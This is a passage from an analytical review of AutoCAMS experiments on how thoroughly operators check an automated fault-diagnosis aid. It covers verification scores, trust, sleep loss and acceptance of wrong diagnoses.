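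Experimenters could in principle calculate an optimum, because they control how quickly each fault develops. For example, if an unreported leak took 90 seconds to push the oxygen level past its outer boundary, the operator would need to check the oxygen level at least once every 90 seconds to be sure of catching it. The experimenters would then have to record how often the operator opened each reading, since someone could click on the nitrogen readings 19 times a minute and never see the oxygen leak. Whether checking that often was worthwhile would depend on how often the alarm failed and how much the other tasks mattered.

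## How far below the benchmark did operators fall?

In the AutoCAMS experiments, operators with the diagnostic aid opened on average between 60% and 97% of the readings in the benchmark. The table gives each group's mean verification score on faults that the aid diagnosed correctly.

| Experiment | Group | Students | Benchmark | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | All students | 23 | Relevant parameters | 60% |
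| Sleep-loss experiment (2011) | Rested, by day | 32 | Necessary parameters | 92% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Aid had never failed | 22 | Necessary parameters | 92.0% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | All students with an aid | 42 | Necessary parameters | 93.5% |
| Sleep-loss experiment (2011) | The same students, awake for over 20 hours | 32 | Necessary parameters | 97% |
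| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Aid had failed once, at the start | 22 | Necessary parameters | 97.4% |

Apart from the first row, the scores are close together. In three experiments, rested students who had never seen the aid make a mistake opened 92% to 93.5% of the necessary parameters. Students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis scored about 97%, as did students who had gone a night without sleep.

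### Why one score is so much lower

Bahner and colleagues used the longer list of relevant parameters. A student can open every necessary reading and still score 60% on that list, so the choice of list alone could explain a score of 60%. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues could have shown how far apart the two scores usually are, but they published an average only for the necessary parameters.

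Some evidence suggests that the students in the 2008 experiment also checked less by the stricter standard. Late in both experiments, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In 2008, more than half of the students accepted it without opening every reading they needed to expose the error, compared with one in six of the aided students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. The comparison is weak because it rests on one fault per person, but the gap is large and doesn't depend on the longer list.

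Training may have contributed. It took about as long in both experiments, but Manzey and colleagues gave a test at the end of it, and Bahner and colleagues report no such test. Some of the students in the 2008 experiment may therefore not have known which readings to open.

The task had also changed. In the version Bahner and colleagues used, any subsystem could break down, so there were more explanations to rule out than in the later version, where only the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems failed. The score may also have been slightly lower because it excluded readings the student opened before acknowledging the alarm. Other work probably doesn't explain the low score, since the communication icon appeared about once a minute in 2008 and about twice a minute in the later version. Faults came at almost the same rate in both, roughly one every seven minutes.

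The test, the range of faults and the counting rule all differed, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The 60% is best not compared directly with the figures in the other rows. A narrower puzzle in those rows is why students who had learned the necessary readings still left out up to 8% of them.

### Three aids and a manual group

Manzey and colleagues designed their first experiment partly to test whether people check less when the aid does more. They randomly divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout, and each of the others used one of the three versions of AFIRA.

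The session consisted of five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used AFIRA in the middle three. Each block had six faults, matched across blocks for type and complexity, and all the groups faced the same ones. The researchers predicted that students with more automated aids would verify diagnoses less carefully, and that people would neglect more of a check when it took more effort.

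The aids improved performance. In the three aided blocks, students with an aid got almost all of their first repair orders right, compared with 91% in the manual group. Students with the most automated version sent a correct order after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for the other two aided groups. They also reported the largest drop in workload.

The students opened 93.5% of the necessary parameters, even though their aids were always right and made the job easier, which gave them good reason to stop checking. Manzey and colleagues wrote that the neglect of checking looked weaker at first sight than they had expected. The three aided groups did not differ significantly in their overall score, but with 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the aids.

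### Longer checks were less complete

Students completed less of the check when faults were more complex. They completed 97.6% of it for the simplest faults, which two readings would confirm, 93.1% for faults that required three or four readings, and 91.1% for the most complex, which required two readings and two test actions.

The number of steps in longer checks can't explain the decline, because the score is a share of the steps. If students had omitted steps at the same rate for every fault, all three scores would have been the same. Instead, they omitted 2.4% of the steps for simple faults, 6.9% for medium ones and 8.9% for the hardest. Most of the increase occurred between simple and medium faults. Medium faults require no test actions, so the difficulty of those actions can't be the only cause either.

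This fits the prediction that people skimp more on checks that take more effort. Memory could also account for it, because a student has to recall which three or four readings belong to a particular fault and may have learned a long list less well than a short one. The scores would be the same whether a student decided not to open a fourth reading or forgot that there was one.

The percentages also understate how many diagnoses remained unconfirmed, since one missing step can leave a diagnosis ambiguous. A score of 97.6% on the two-step check for simple faults means students missed about one step in every 21 faults. A score of 91.1% on the four-step check for the hardest faults means they missed about one step in every three faults. If students who fell short on the hardest faults always missed exactly one step, they left about 36% of those diagnoses unconfirmed. The share falls to 18% if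 they always skipped the two test actions together, and to 9% if they skipped the whole check. For the simple faults, the same calculation gives between 2% and 5%. A drop of six or seven points in the mean score could therefore correspond to a much larger rise in the share of diagnoses that students accepted without proof.

### Which steps people skipped with the most automated aid

The three aided groups checked simple and medium faults about equally well. They differed only on the hardest faults, where students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the others. Manzey and colleagues found that most of these students had opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the test actions.

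A test action requires handling the controls, which opening a reading does not. Students with the two less automated aids handled the controls during every repair, but those with the most automated aid had no reason to touch them except for a test action. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students got used to leaving the controls alone after the repair order, and that the habit carried over to the checks they made before it.

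Their measurements from the final block offer some support. When all the students returned to manual work, those who had used the two less automated aids kept the oxygen level within its target range better than they had in the first block. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than before. These students seem to have missed practice at manual control, and someone who is out of practice may be reluctant to intervene just to test a diagnosis. But the final block came after the omissions, so these results don't establish what caused them.

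Skipping test actions would also save time, which may partly explain why this group sent its repair orders more than seven seconds sooner. The rest of the difference could come from not having to use the repair menu. The two groups that did use it took almost exactly the same time, even though one of them also had a list of recommended actions.

An earlier experiment with essentially the same task suggests the opposite. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) found that when the aid carried out the repair, operators used the attention this freed to assess the fault. They concluded that a highly automated aid can improve people's understanding of a fault, provided the display makes information easy to look up.

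The two results conflict less than they appear to, because people may have checked more when checking did not delay the repair. In the 2002 experiment, the veto period was fixed, so checking caused no delay. In the later experiment, every second of checking delayed the repair. Manzey and colleagues mention this difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, as reasons why the earlier result is hard to interpret.

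On this evidence, a more automated aid seems to discourage the checks that require people to do something the aid has otherwise taken over, rather than all checks.

### Checking after a night without sleep

If people skip steps because checking takes effort, they might skip more when they are exhausted. Robert Hockey, a psychologist who helped develop the original CAMS simulation, and his colleagues reported in 1998 that operators who had lost a night's sleep sampled less information while monitoring. In an experiment published in 2011, the Berlin group tested whether tired people would also rely more on a diagnostic aid.

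Thirty-two engineering students each worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. They got up at 8 a.m. on both days, which the researchers checked with a motion sensor, so they had been awake for 20 hours when the night session began. Half of the students had the day session first. Half used the version of AFIRA that only diagnoses, and the other half used the version that carries out the repair. As in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three.

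The students were more tired at night. They rated their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.44 by day, and their reaction time on a simple test rose from 293 to 309 milliseconds. Yet they opened more of the necessary parameters at night (97%, compared with 92% by day) and spent longer on each diagnosis (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6).

The extra time could mean only that tired people are slow. Slowness would not make anyone open more of the necessary readings, so the difference in the score is better evidence of fuller checking. That evidence is not overwhelming, because a gap this large would turn up by chance nearly one time in twenty if tiredness made no difference. The score did not depend on which version of the aid the students had. The researchers did not report results separately for the hardest faults, where the effect of the most automated aid had appeared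 before.

The researchers explained the result with Hockey's theory of compensatory control, in which people under strain put more effort into the task they consider most important and let lesser tasks slip. The other results fit this theory reasonably well. The students rated their effort higher at night, and they became slower to click on the communication icon as the session went on. However, their carbon dioxide entries were no less punctual at night than by day. The researchers added that sleep-deprived people tend to take fewer risks, and that the students may have known they were prone to errors and checked more to compensate.

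They also suggest that a sleepy person may click through the readings partly to stay awake, because supervising AutoCAMS with an aid is not very demanding. If so, the fuller checking would be weak evidence of how the students judged the aid, and it might disappear in a busier job. The verification score can't rule this out, because opening extra readings doesn't lower it.

Whichever explanation is right, the students could probably have checked more during the day than they did. The same students, with the same training, opened 97% of the necessary parameters when they were tired, so they must have known about most of the readings they skipped when they were rested. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this. Students who saw a single wrong diagnosis at the start later opened 97.4% of the necessary parameters, compared with 92.0% for those who saw none. Because the researchers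 had assigned students to the groups at random, those who checked less were probably capable of checking as much as the others.

A lack of energy does not seem to explain the undersampling either, because an operator whose effort lapsed for that reason should do worst at 6 a.m. after a night awake. The students seem instead to have adjusted how much effort they put into checking, making less when they felt alert and the aid had given them no cause for concern. They were still holding back effort and undersampling by the checklist, but this is closer to a judgement, conscious or not, about how much checking the situation needed. That judgement could be sound or unsound.

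The finding applies only to the seconds after an alarm. Hockey's tired operators sampled less while monitoring the system, which is a different activity, and the Berlin researchers did not report how often their students looked at the readings when AFIRA was silent. A sleepy operator might verify every diagnosis carefully but pay less attention between alarms.

### What people check without an aid

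All these scores come from people who had an aid. To show that the aid made them check less, the researchers would also need to know how completely people check the same readings when they diagnose faults without it. Manzey and colleagues had a manual group in their first experiment and logged its clicks, but they analysed sampling only for the three groups with AFIRA. They could also have compared each student's checking with and without the aid, because the aided groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks. The sleep-loss experiment had manual blocks too, but its published results do not include sampling scores for them.

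The results suggest that people without an aid do not always open everything, even though they have no diagnosis to fall back on. The manual group in the first experiment got 91% of its first repair orders right in the middle three blocks, so in the other 9% its members had either missed a reading or misunderstood what they saw. Their accuracy cannot replace the missing scores, because a student can find the right cause without completing the check. On one of the hardest faults, a student who opens both readings, skips the test actions and guesses between the two remaining causes will be right about half the time, having completed only half of the check.

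If the manual group had opened 99% of the necessary parameters, the 93.5% in the aided groups would suggest that AFIRA had made people less thorough. If the manual group had opened 93%, the aid would have made no difference, and the missing steps would reflect how carefully these students did the job in general. If it had opened 88%, people would have checked more thoroughly with the aid than without it, perhaps because they knew which readings to look up once they had a named fault.

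Even with those figures, a higher score in the manual group could come from a wider search as well as from greater caution. People who start without a diagnosis must search for the cause, and are likely to open many readings along the way, including some necessary ones only by chance.

The lack of a baseline weakens the claim that automation caused the students to fall short of the checklist, but not the finding that they fell short, which is all that the behavioural definition of complacency requires. The best evidence that automation caused the shortfall is a comparison within the second experiment, where one wrong diagnosis from the aid removed about two-thirds of it. This suggests that much of the incomplete checking depended on the students' experience with the aid, although the wrong diagnosis might also have made them more careful about everything.

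## Does checking decline while the automation keeps working?

A student who leaves out 8% of the necessary readings may have done so from the start, or may have opened them all at first and then grown lax. Reichenbach and colleagues give reasons to expect people to grow lax. When an aid gives a correct diagnosis, the operator trusts it a little more and puts a little less effort into checking the next one. If skipping a check does no harm, the operator has saved some work and becomes more likely to skip another. After a wrong diagnosis, the operator trusts the aid less and goes back to checking. The researchers expected one failure to change people's behaviour much more than one success.

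They liken the gradual decline to "learned carelessness", which Lüdtke and Möbus (2005) used to predict pilots' mistakes in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*. Their computer model starts with the correct procedure for operating a cockpit system and degrades it as experience might degrade a pilot's own version. For example, a pilot who has always found the autopilot in the expected mode might stop reading the mode display. The method then searches exhaustively for errors that the degraded procedure could cause. Lüdtke and Möbus tried it on the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small twin-engine aircraft, at Lufthansa's flight training centre. The model can help designers anticipate errors, but it isn't evidence that pilots grow careless, because it is built on that assumption.

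If the hypothesis is right, more reliable automation gives people more opportunity to learn carelessness. An operator who skips ten checks in a row has an 11% chance of missing no errors if the aid is wrong in one of five diagnoses, and a 90% chance if it is wrong in one of a hundred.

AutoCAMS should suit this kind of learning well. The alarm turns green about a minute after a correct repair order, so even students who had not checked AFIRA's diagnosis soon found out that it was right. In a job where nobody learns for weeks whether a diagnosis was correct, people who skipped a check would not get this quick reassurance.

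A steady shortfall of 8% still counts as undersampling under the checklist, but it is not evidence of learned carelessness. If people were learning to be careless, trust should rise and the verification score should fall as correct diagnoses accumulate. After a failure, trust should fall and the score should rise, and the score should then begin to fall again as trust recovers.

### Scores from block to block

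The Berlin group published two experiments in 2008 that differed in the failures students met during training. In one, by Bahner and colleagues (here called the missed-alarm experiment), AFIRA failed to report some faults. In the other, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (the false-diagnosis experiment), AFIRA reported the faults but gave the wrong cause for some of them. The table shows what happened to checking in the missed-alarm experiment and the later ones while AFIRA's diagnoses were correct.

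| Experiment | Students | What the researchers counted | Correct diagnoses | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-alarm experiment (Bahner and colleagues) | 23 | Relevant parameters | 9 | None detected |
| Missed-alarm experiment (Bahner and colleagues) | 23 | Readings opened per minute before a fault | 9 | None detected |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | Relevant parameters | 18 | Fell |
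| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | Necessary parameters | 18 | None detected |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | Necessary parameters | 20 | None detected |
| Sleep-loss experiment (2011) | 32 | Necessary parameters | 18 in each session | None detected |

"None detected" means that chance could easily have produced the differences between blocks, not that the scores were identical.

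In the missed-alarm experiment, Bahner and colleagues divided the first nine faults into three sets of three and compared the averages, since a score based on a single fault would fluctuate too much. In the last set, students verified diagnoses about as thoroughly as in the first and opened about as many readings while the alarm was silent.

The session may have started too late to catch a decline. The students had already practised with AFIRA for three 20-minute units, during which it correctly diagnosed every fault it reported. In the 1993 experiment, the gap between people with constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. If students in the missed-alarm experiment had grown lax that quickly, they would have done so during practice, and their score in the session would have been low but steady. The 60% average fits this explanation, but the longer list of readings could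 explain it equally well.

Manzey and colleagues cite the false-diagnosis experiment as showing that people check less over time. But they give no figures for the decline, and the experiment's published summary mentions insufficient checking but no change over time. Both 2008 experiments came from the same laboratory, used versions of the same simulation and had 24 participants, so there is no good reason to prefer one result to the other without knowing the size of the decline.

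### Dropping the extra readings

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues found the clearest decline. In it, 42 students received 18 correct diagnoses over two hours. They opened a smaller and smaller share of the relevant parameters, while their score on the necessary parameters stayed level. The pattern did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid.

One score can fall while the other stays the same. In an invented example, two readings are necessary to confirm the diagnosis of a fault, and three more are useful. In the first block, a student opens all five and scores 1 on both measures. By the third block, the student opens the two necessary readings and only one of the others. The score for relevant parameters has fallen to 0.6, because the student opened three of the five, but the score for necessary parameters is still 1 and the diagnosis is as secure as before.

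Manzey and colleagues call this an "optimization of information sampling". The students had learned which readings were necessary and stopped opening the rest. General carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless students would have skipped some of the necessary readings too, and their score on the necessary parameters would have fallen.

Practice alone might also have produced the narrowing, since a student who diagnoses faults by hand would presumably learn which readings to ignore. Without sampling scores for the manual group, we can't tell how much of the decline depended on having an aid that was always right.

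The extra readings may instead have served as a margin of safety, which would make their loss more worrying. A student who misreads a flow meter may notice the mistake when the history graph doesn't fit. Once the student stops opening the graph, they can't catch the mistake that way, but their score on the necessary parameters stays the same. People may also drop the least useful readings first and the essential ones later, in which case two hours captured only the start of a longer decline. There was no sign of this in the experiment, but it can't be ruled out.

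Opening fewer readings did not save the students much time, since the interval from alarm to first repair order did not change significantly across the three blocks. According to the hypothesis, people skip the next check because they are rewarded with saved effort, so the reward here was either small or something other than saved time.

### Trust rose, but checking did not fall

Manzey and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly in their second experiment by varying how long AFIRA worked before it failed and whether it had also failed earlier. The 88 students, all using the most automated version of the aid, formed four groups of 22. Two groups worked for one 30-minute block and received five correct diagnoses, while the other two worked for four blocks and received 20. One group from each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all four groups received one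 at the end.

Only the two long groups could show a change from block to block. These students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and again at the end. The researchers placed the question among 17 others about the simulation's components to make its purpose less obvious.

Trust changed much as the hypothesis predicts. In the group with no early failure, it was already fairly high after practice and rose over the first three blocks. When AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block, trust fell slightly below its starting level.

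In the group that received a wrong diagnosis at the start, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. A second failure, at the end, lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

Students who had seen no early failure opened 92.0% of the necessary parameters, with no significant decline as their trust in the automation increased. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4%, and they kept this up while their trust recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues report an F value of 1.11 for the change across blocks. F compares the differences between blocks with the ordinary fluctuation in people's scores, and is around 1 when the blocks differ only by chance. F was 9.43 for the fall in relevant parameters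 in the earlier experiment.

Manzey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the gradual effect of success and the sharp effect of failure both determined how much students checked. Their results support this for failure. They also found that success raised trust, but they did not find that the extra trust reduced checking. Students who had seen a longer run of correct diagnoses were not significantly more likely to accept the wrong one at the end, which the researchers acknowledge was somewhat contrary to their expectations.

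One possible reason is the instruction to cross-check every diagnosis, which a person can follow even while believing that the aid is almost always right. Trust would then affect checking only if it grew strong enough to make the instruction seem pointless, or if the person started to forget the instruction. The students had heard the warning a couple of hours earlier, so they were unlikely to have forgotten it.

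### The students who went on to accept a wrong diagnosis

An average can stay nearly level while a few people become much less careful. If the scores of seven out of 32 students fell by 15 points and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by only about three points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The sleep-loss experiment provides some evidence of such a minority.

The researchers found no significant change in checking from block to block across all 32 students, by day or by night. AFIRA gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the last aided block in each student's second session. Sixteen students received it by day, and seven accepted it. Only one student accepted it at night, too few for a comparison, so the researchers looked more closely at the daytime group.

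The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 75.5% of the necessary parameters on average, compared with 94.9% for the nine who rejected it. The researchers report that the seven checked less and less as the session went on, while the nine remained careful, and the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant. On the wrong diagnosis, the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary parameters and the nine opened all of them.

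This is the best evidence in the AutoCAMS experiments that some people gradually stop making essential checks. But the researchers grouped the students by their behavior at the end, which can make checking appear to decline even if it didn't.

Suppose that students' checking habits never change. Each student opens all the necessary readings on a random 80% of faults and half of them on the other 20%, for an average of 90%. Suppose also that the diagnosis of the last fault is wrong, and that students who check it completely reject it while those who make half a check accept it. If an investigator then divides the students by outcome, those who accepted the diagnosis will appear to have fallen from 90% to 50% on the last fault, and those who rejected it will appear to have risen from 90% to 100%, only because the division sorts students by how they happened to check that fault.

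The researchers' test was open to this problem because the wrong diagnosis was the last of the four points in time it compared. If their averages weight the four points equally, the seven students opened about 80% of the necessary parameters in the three ordinary blocks, and the nine opened about 93%. A substantial part of the apparent decline would then come from the drop to 61.5% on a single fault, and sorting the students this way would tend to produce a drop there.

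The seven students had already checked less during the ordinary blocks, which sorting by a chance lapse at the end would not explain. That gap suggests a real difference between people, perhaps in conscientiousness or in how well they remembered the necessary readings. But with only seven students in the group, one or two unusually careless people could account for much of the gap and much of any downward trend.

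Bahner and colleagues made a similar comparison in the missed-alarm experiment but used only the first nine faults, all of which AFIRA had diagnosed correctly. Students who later accepted a wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant parameters, compared with 89% for those who later rejected it. The gap did not change significantly over time, and neither group's checking declined. These scores exclude the final fault, so the comparison avoids the problem in the sleep-loss analysis.

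The two experiments use different benchmarks, so their percentages are not comparable, but their trends should be. Together, the trends better support the idea that some people check less than others throughout a session than the idea that careful people become careless during it. A useful follow-up would first identify the students whose checking declined, using only their ordinary blocks, and then examine how those students responded to a wrong diagnosis.

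### What one failure changes

Failures had a clearer effect than successes. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the extra checking that followed a single wrong diagnosis lasted through 20 correct ones. The students who checked more did not take significantly longer to reach a decision, so any time the extra readings added was small.

The benefit lasted even as trust recovered, so checking doesn't seem to have simply followed trust. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects stated trust. A failure may also teach something that later successes don't undo, even when they make the aid look more reliable, as twenty correct diagnoses did here. The students had heard in training that AFIRA was not perfect, but those who met the early failure had seen for themselves that a confident diagnosis could be wrong.

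It is tempting to conclude that a failure makes people more vigilant in general. The two experiments from 2008 suggest something narrower.

In the missed-alarm experiment, students who had seen AFIRA miss faults in training opened more readings while the alarm was silent, and they continued to do so across all three sets of faults. But when AFIRA reported a fault, they verified its diagnosis no more thoroughly than students who had seen no misses.

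The false-diagnosis experiment produced the opposite pattern. All the students heard that AFIRA might fail, but only some received wrong diagnoses in training. Bahner and colleagues report that these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning, but did not open more readings while the alarm was silent. They treat this last result as exploratory, and it was one of their reasons for running the missed-alarm experiment.

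People seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, although the same aid provided both. The missed alarms were serious enough to change behaviour, since students who experienced them checked more between alarms. The wrong diagnoses apparently didn't make people more cautious about everything, since students who received them didn't check more between alarms.

Research on warning systems similarly distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when no warning sounds. Researchers still disagree about whether the two are independent. In a 1996 study of a simulated process plant, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Bahner and colleagues think it is better for people to judge each function separately, since someone who stopped trusting a good alarm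 because of a bad diagnosis would waste effort watching for faults the alarm would have caught.

The same specificity limits what trainees learn from seeing automation fail. Showing pilots a wrong diagnosis may lead them to check diagnoses but not to look for faults that the system never reports. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience a failure of every automated function they will depend on.

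In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about training. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in which people let an aid's advice replace their own search for information. The AutoCAMS results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students who had seen a wrong diagnosis still left 2.6% of the necessary parameters unchecked. But the results also show that experiencing a failure can reduce the shortfall considerably, at least for a couple of hours.

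### Hours in the laboratory and months at work

There is only weak evidence that people increasingly undersample the necessary parameters. Three experiments with a total of 118 students did not detect an average decline in how often they checked these parameters, and the one analysis that found a decline covers seven people whom the researchers selected by outcome. There is stronger evidence that people check the relevant parameters less over time, but they could do without the readings they gave up.

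This is not strong evidence that checking remains steady in the long run. An experiment with around 40 people would probably not detect a decline of one percentage point over a two-hour session. If an operator's score fell by one point every session, it would drop from 92% to 72% after 20 sessions. Nobody knows whether a decline that small occurs, or whether it would continue at the same rate.

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience usually develop over months and years at work, and that it is difficult to assess how compressing them into a few hours affected the results. If learning depends on the number of correct diagnoses, a short laboratory session can represent a much longer period at work. An operator whose plant develops one fault a month would need 20 months to receive as many diagnoses as the students received in two hours. If the passage of time matters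 more, because people forget warnings and lose practice at checking, a two-hour session can reveal very little.

The students saw AFIRA diagnose only 20 faults, all correctly. An aid that is wrong on average once in 20 diagnoses has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The students had been warned that AFIRA was imperfect, and its record gave them little reason to think the warning no longer applied. An operator who had seen 2,000 correct diagnoses might stop believing such a warning.

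Laboratory conditions also helped to sustain checking. A fault occurred every six or seven minutes, so the students had little time between checks to forget which readings to open. They knew they were in an experiment, and they had learned the task only a day or two before. An operator at work may go weeks without verifying anything. But that operator could lose a job or licence over a wrong repair, whereas the students were paid the same however carefully they checked.

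The sleep-loss experiment could show whether checking declines over a slightly longer period, because its students received another 18 correct diagnoses a week after the first 18. The order of the day and night sessions varied, so comparing everyone's first session with their second would separate the effect of time from the effect of tiredness. The published analysis compares only day with night.

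## Does incomplete checking explain why operators accept wrong diagnoses?

Skipping a necessary reading can do harm only when the aid is wrong, because the operator may then order the wrong repair. Researchers call this a commission error. Incomplete checking doesn't fully explain these errors, since quite a few students in the AutoCAMS experiments made them even after opening every necessary reading.

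The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis that AFIRA gave at the end of each experiment.

| Experiment | Students | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-alarm experiment (Bahner and colleagues) | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, by day | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| False-diagnosis experiment (2008) | 24 | 5 (21%) |
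| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier failure | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, by night | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier failure | 44 | 2 (5%) |

The students in the missed-alarm experiment did worst. Most of them believed the wrong diagnosis, even though AFIRA had failed to report two faults earlier in the same session, which gave them good reason to doubt the alarm.

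In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 13 of the 14 people in the manual group diagnosed the fault correctly without an aid, so it was not especially hard to identify. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 got it wrong. If the aid made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the manual group would occur by chance only about one time in 80. The manual group had spent three more blocks diagnosing faults by hand, which may have helped a little. But the aided students had not lost the skill. In the final block, without AFIRA, they diagnosed faults faster than at the start and about as accurately.

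The researchers expected more errors with the more automated aids but did not find them. Six of 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis with the least automated version, seven of 14 with the middle one and five of 14 with the most automated. The students with the most automated version had skipped the most test actions on hard faults, so the results don't support the idea that skipping tests led to more errors, though groups of 14 are too small to rule it out.

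### Students who had opened every reading

Incomplete checking looks like the main cause in the missed-alarm experiment. Bahner and colleagues found that about 80% of the 17 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to expose it. Incomplete checking was less common among the people who made this error in two later experiments by Manzey and colleagues. In the first, seven of the 18 had checked incompletely and the other 11 had opened everything. In the second, six of the 11 had checked incompletely and five had opened everything. Counting 80% of 17 students as 14, incomplete checks preceded 27 of the 46 errors in the three experiments, a little under 60%.

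Some of the errors that followed incomplete checking probably had another cause. One contradictory reading is enough to reject a diagnosis, so a student who opened that reading but skipped another already had the evidence. To know how much skipping a reading raised the risk of error, we would also need to know how many of the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had skipped one. In the first experiment, 24 aided students rejected it. If nine of them had checked incompletely, students who skipped readings would have been about as likely to accept the diagnosis as students who opened them all. Manzey and colleagues don't give that number, but they found no significant difference in verification scores on this fault between students who accepted the diagnosis and students who rejected it. But the students who rejected it could stop checking early, which would lower their scores.

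In the daytime results of the sleep-loss experiment, by contrast, incomplete checking seems to have mattered a great deal. The nine students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had all completed the check. The seven who accepted it had completed 61.5% of the check on average, so at most four of them can have finished it. Every student in the daytime group who skipped a necessary reading accepted the wrong diagnosis. But incomplete checking can't explain why 16 students in the other two experiments accepted AFIRA's wrong diagnosis after opening everything.

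### How long they spent on each reading

Those students might have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe AFIRA anyway, or they might never have noticed it. To look for signs that they had noticed, Manzey and colleagues examined the average time students spent on each reading they opened. For example, a hypothetical student who opens three readings and orders a repair after 12 seconds averages four seconds per reading. If the same three readings take 18 seconds on the next fault, the average rises to six.

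While AFIRA was right, the students who later accepted its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as the others, so they were not generally hasty. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

The slowdown could be entirely a result of noticing the error, because a student who sees that the diagnosis is wrong has to work out the real fault before ordering a repair. It therefore doesn't show that reading more slowly helps people catch errors. The unchanged pace of the other students is more informative, because someone who registers that a flow meter contradicts the aid, and weighs one against the other, would probably hesitate. But the analysis combined the 11 students who had opened everything with the seven who had not, and some of those seven may not have slowed down because they never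 opened a reading that contradicted AFIRA.

### What they remembered seeing

The second experiment tested this more directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to state what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had checked and how the critical readings related to each other.

Of the five students who had opened every necessary reading and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not give a clear reason for going against it. Among the 77 students who rejected the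 diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing effect". It resembles inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view, even when they are looking at it, because their attention is elsewhere. Manzey and colleagues doubt that the students misunderstood the readings or twisted them to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the evidence was unambiguous.

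The recall test does not rule out every other explanation. Some students might have noticed the true nitrogen flow and dismissed it, then recalled a normal flow because the diagnosis they had just accepted implied one. The students who rejected the diagnosis also had an advantage in recall, because they had spent longer on the readings and a surprising value is easier to remember than an ordinary one. The researchers could have measured how well students remember unsurprising readings by stopping some sessions after a correct diagnosis. Still, the recall errors and the steady reading pace, which come from different experiments, both suggest that most of these students did not notice the contradiction.

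### Putting the display where people have to look

An experiment from 1997 reached a similar result without relying on memory. Moving the automated display to the centre of the screen had not helped people catch failures in the flight simulation from the 1993 experiment. In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) laid the automated display over the tracking display. Participants had to look in its direction to do the manual task, but still missed automation failures.

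This makes it hard to attribute the misses to where people's eyes were pointing, but it does not establish exactly what they looked at, since someone can follow a moving target without focusing on a gauge drawn over it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots in a cockpit simulator looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about which mode it was in.

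People can also fail to use evidence that they don't have to look for. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, pilots used aids that identified whether ice had formed on the wings or the tailplane. When an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They may not have noticed the feel, or they may have noticed it and trusted the aid more. Either way, a more complete scan of the instruments would not have given them this evidence.

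### Perfect scores without attention

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 42 aided students earned a perfect verification score on the final fault and then ordered the wrong repair. By the checklist, their checking was eutactic (optimal), so an investigator who had only their click logs and did not know that the diagnosis was wrong could not have faulted it.

The same thing could have happened on the ordinary faults, and the results would not show it. When AFIRA is right, a student who merely clicks through the readings gets the same score and makes the same successful repair as one who thinks about each reading. The average score of 93.5% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the necessary checking students did attentively.

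This also affects how we interpret the steady scores over time. The students could have kept opening readings while thinking less and less about them. The timing gives no sign of this. They took about as long to reach a decision even as they opened fewer readings, so they can't have spent much less time on each one. But the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis at their normal pace show that time is a poor measure of thought.

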